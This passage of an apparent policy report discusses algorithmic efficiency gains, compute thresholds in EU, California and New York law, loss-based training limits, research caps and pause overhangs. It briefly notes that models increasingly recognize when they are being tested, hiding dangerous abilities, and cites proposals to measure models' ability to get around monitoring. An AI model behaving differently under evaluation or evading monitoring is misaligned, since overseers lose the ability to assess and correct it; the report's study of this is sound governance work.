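METR's finding does not test that condition, because Anthropic's chips and staff kept growing, whereas a software explosion must continue without growth in either. Adopting good coding agents could also raise the rate of progress once, with no further acceleration. To distinguish this from a software explosion, outsiders would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating after accounting for growth in compute and staff.

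### Research tasks completed by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organization. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had grown too. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. The agents add to the demand for compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

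EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, whereas Tadepalli's capability is the share of all research tasks that AI can do. Researchers may also choose harder tasks as the agents improve. In its September analysis, OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

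Success also depended on the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Better code for running models is one way to fit more automated researchers onto the same chips, and this was among the work the agents did worst.

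## Setting compute limits while algorithms improve

Governments that want to supervise the most capable AI models, or to stop companies from building stronger ones, usually regulate the size of training runs. These rules weaken as algorithms improve, because a run below the limit can then produce a model that once required a run above it.

### Why regulators count compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. This makes compute a useful measure for lawmakers. California's AI law, SB 53, lists what the state's Department of Technology should consider when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, developers should be able to tell as early as possible whether the law covers them, and the test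 should be simple and verifiable by outsiders.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk and name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties in verifying an agreement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives another reason to regulate training. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and once it exists, other countries cannot reliably confirm that its owner has deleted every copy.

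Three jurisdictions have written compute thresholds into law.

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force since August 2025 |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million a year, for some duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million a year, for some duties | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

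Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must test it, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents, but can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

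California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill text from the New York State Senate uses the same two thresholds. According to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the bill in March 2026 to bring an earlier state law into line with California's.

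California's threshold doesn't fall automatically. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The legislature acknowledges in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### How fast a threshold erodes

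If a capability takes C units of training compute today, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C / g^t

The time until the requirement falls to some lower level, L, is

t = ln(C / L) / ln g

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. A gaming card that performs 10^14 operations per second supplies about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, or about 1/33,000 of the requirement. The table shows how many years the requirement would take to fall to that level and to two intermediate levels.

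| Gain per year | Years to 10^25 FLOP | Years to 10^23 FLOP (eight H100s for a year) | Years to 3 × 10^21 FLOP (one gaming card for a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The gains come from the studies of released models described earlier, and Barnett gives the same range of 3 to 60. The highest figure is Scher's weighted average for catching up with existing models. Byrnes's figure for learning algorithms alone is 1.3-fold a year, and at that rate the requirement would take about 40 years to fall to a single card.

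The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that every gain carries over to smaller training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixtures of experts might make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. As the requirement falls, the runs get smaller, so such inventions help less.

At the 60 tokens per parameter that Nesov guesses for some Claude models, a run of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would train a network of about 3 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens. For the table to hold, a network that small would have to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Small models have caught up quickly on reasoning, but they still recall fewer facts, and their developers trained them on large clusters, often with the help of bigger models. The first column is much more reliable than the last because the fall from 10^26 to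 10^25 FLOP stays close to the scales at which researchers measured the gains.

### The largest users also gain

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The "access effect" lets more people train a model of a given capability. The "performance effect" lets everyone get a better model from the same investment. The companies that invest most therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while older ones spread.

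Suppose one company can afford 10^27 FLOP and another only 10^24. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, the smaller company needs 6.3 years to match what the larger one can do today. By then the larger company will have used the same algorithms to move ahead. If algorithmic gains are greater at larger scales, its lead in effective compute will widen.

On this argument, a compute threshold is useful as an early warning even though better algorithms make it less effective over time. Governments that watch the largest training runs can learn which capabilities will later become widely available, and use the time in between to prepare defenses. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, a thousandfold difference in compute gives them three years.

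If a model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, it remains dangerous even after the leading models have moved far beyond it. Better models might help defenders, but some defenses, such as stockpiles of medicine, take years to build however capable the models are.

Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument is also strongest when everyone has similar algorithms. A company with much better algorithms can reach a new capability before a rival with more compute does, and regulators who watch only the largest training runs may miss that capability.

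### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that this has already happened. As Kaplan reported, algorithms have dominated recent progress, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. On the same day, fellow Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish added that this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

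Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but it must publish a report before release and notify the state of incidents only for models above that threshold. For other models, the law only encourages developers to report incidents. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside these California duties, however capable it was.

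Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute than the legal threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He attributes a threefold gain to newer pretraining methods, so a model equal to Fable 5.0 would now take about 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, one year of improvement has lowered the compute needed to match one of the strongest public models to the legal threshold.

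The figures also affect plans for international agreements. backslashN cites Plan A, which would let researchers publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than assumed in the plan, governments have to monitor smaller clusters or accept a shorter pause. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

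### Lower thresholds and additional tests

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do, so the change might bring more Anthropic models than rival models under the rules.

Cutting a compute threshold tenfold offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, but only one year if it grows tenfold. Lawmakers could instead schedule regular reductions, but they would have to choose a rate. If they assumed a threefold gain each year and the real gain was tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. With the opposite mistake, it would be 37 times too low, and developers of many harmless models would have to comply.

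How far the threshold should fall also depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to control a fixed capability must fall as fast as algorithms improve. One meant to cover only the world's leading models must track the compute those models use, which can rise even while the compute needed for a given capability falls. SB 53 has the second purpose, since the yearly review must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier".

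*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), addressed mainly to the US federal government, combines a compute threshold with a financial test. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the financial test exempts universities and small companies but can't extend coverage to a model that falls below the compute threshold.

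The leading companies easily meet such a financial test today. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if research accounts for only a fraction of that, the company is far above the threshold. But a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations, the cost of a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year. A financial test can keep covering the largest companies, but it does little about a small company that later reproduces their results.

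Anthropic suggests replacing the compute test with a capability test if dangerous models become cheap enough to train, and proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. A capability test would measure the danger more directly, would not need an estimate of g, and would cover gains made after training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after training, including letting a model use more compute when answering. California counts the compute used in reinforcement learning but not the compute a finished model uses to reason.

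Developers can run most capability tests only after training a model, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent its creation. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Regulators can partly avoid these problems by using compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. The compute threshold could then be fairly low, because a harmless model above it would need only a test.

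### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes limits based on pretraining loss instead of compute. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss at the same compute, so regulators would not need to adjust a loss-based limit as those algorithms improve.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. A model in that range would give the correct next token a typical probability of about 50% on OpenAI's test text, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they meet a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. That goal could be to develop a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of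 trouble.

The limit might soon apply. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, and GPT-5.5 had about the same. At the rate METR found for OpenAI's recent models, the loss would fall from there to 0.70 in a little over a year.

Davidmanheim objects that losses per token aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, or 90 in total. A second model splits the same passage into 130 tokens and has the same total loss. Its average loss is 90 / 130 = 0.69, so it would seem to have reached Pachocki's range although it predicts the text no better. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not yet proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment is easy. Dividing the total loss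 by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same test text. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage summarizes:

- Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.
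- The measured value depends partly on how a company organizes training and formats the test.
- A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than better pretraining.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index with a loss of 0.876, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of about 0.902. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

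Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to get around monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", so the two differ mainly over how heavily to rely on loss. In a survey of reactions, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who was unsure that loss was the right measure. The employee still thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

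Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that unused algorithmic discoveries would pile up under any limit on finished models, as in the case Larsen and colleagues describe. Anyone who later ignored the limit, or obtained the methods without having agreed to it, could use them all at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap developers' compute or require a delay before they use new models. Davidmanheim agrees that limiting pretraining alone is not enough and would begin by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

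### Restricting research

If algorithmic progress erodes every limit on compute, governments could try to slow the progress itself. A 2025 proposal for an international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues combines this with limits on compute. As Barnett summarizes it, countries would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centers and track new chips. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold, such as work that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models.

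Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, six months of research cuts the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. At 60-fold a year, the compute needed falls to just over an eighth. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and untracked hardware only difficult to bring back under control. Governments can't make researchers forget a published method the way they can find and remove a chip.

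A cap on compute might slow research without rules about what people may study, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how strict a cap would have to be. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total operations and hardware speed used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The table shows some of these innovations.

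| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW, 2018 | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Spreads a model's training over the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up comparisons between tokens | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

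A gaming card that performs 10^14 operations per second could do the arithmetic for the transformer experiments in less than five days. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 took almost no computation, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some of these still require many chips, as ZeRO did.

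Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and infers that American chip export limits probably won't do so in rival countries either. But the published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing of ideas on large models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could have economized, so a cap might have prevented even fewer innovations than the count suggests.

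A count of innovations is also a poor measure of their value. If the experiments by Gundlach's team are right, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain between 2012 and 2023. Even a strict cap would have allowed the transformer's development, but most of its benefit appeared only in much larger training runs. The Chinchilla correction came from a series of runs that used a lot of compute. A cap might therefore let people find valuable methods while preventing them from learning how well the methods work at scale.

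Compute per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding experiments that used almost none. If that continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, on the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025.

Direct restrictions on research would be harder to define and to accept. The same work can lower the cost of a medical model and make a dangerous model possible, and Barnett acknowledges that restrictions would delay benefits as well as risks. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping restrictions as narrow as possible and suggests regularly interviewing researchers about their work. Interviews might be practical because few people can currently advance the frontier, but they would be far less effective if AI systems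 did the research, as they increasingly do at Anthropic and OpenAI. In that case, limiting how companies use their chips would matter more than limiting what people may study.

### Whether a halt would build an overhang

A common argument against halting large training runs is that better algorithms and more chips would build up an overhang in the meantime, making AI progress more abrupt. AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Researchers would lose the chance to learn from a series of gradually improving systems, which Belrose considers essential for making AI safe.

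The size of the jump depends on what else stops. Suppose that before the halt, compute in the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer could use at the end of a two-year halt if everything the halt didn't cover continued at the same pace. The last column converts this increase to the capability scale of Ho and colleagues.

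| What stops for two years | Effective compute at the end | Jump, as a share of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 160 times | 0.8 |
| Large runs and growth in hardware | 9 times | 0.35 |
| Large runs and algorithmic research | 18 times | 0.45 |
| All three | No change | 0 |

Halting only training runs thus leaves a large overhang, as Belrose feared. But two years of uninterrupted progress would have produced the same 160-fold increase. Under these assumptions, the first model after the halt would be no more capable than the one developers would have had by that date without it. Everyone would have had two more years without such models, but the models would arrive more suddenly.

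The real jump could well be smaller. Companies would have less reason to buy chips for training runs they were not allowed to start, and algorithmic research would slow without large runs to test its results. Developers would also need time to make new methods work together at full scale. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be a small example. If gw is right that two years of unused improvements caused it, the company released them over several models and at least six months, which was faster than before but not all at once.

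Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how people use the time. If safety researchers can make good progress with existing models, two extra years are valuable even if a jump follows. If they mostly learn from each new generation of models, as Belrose argues, they may be less prepared for the jump than for the same progress in steps. To address this, Pachocki proposes tying the end of a pause to a specific achievement in monitoring rather than to a date. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon be able to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

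Governments could also avoid the jump by raising a limit gradually. If they spread the 160-fold increase evenly over two years, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold every six months. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei has proposed a speed limit on AI development, and Anthropic has put off one large training run until January 2027.

A gradual release works only while governments still control the training runs that matter. If algorithms improve threefold a year during a two-year halt, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start needs about 10^25 at the end. Governments would have to lower the limit ninefold to keep the same models out of reach, and monitor many more clusters to enforce it. Restricting research would slow the fall in required compute and leave developers with fewer unused improvements to apply when the halt ended.
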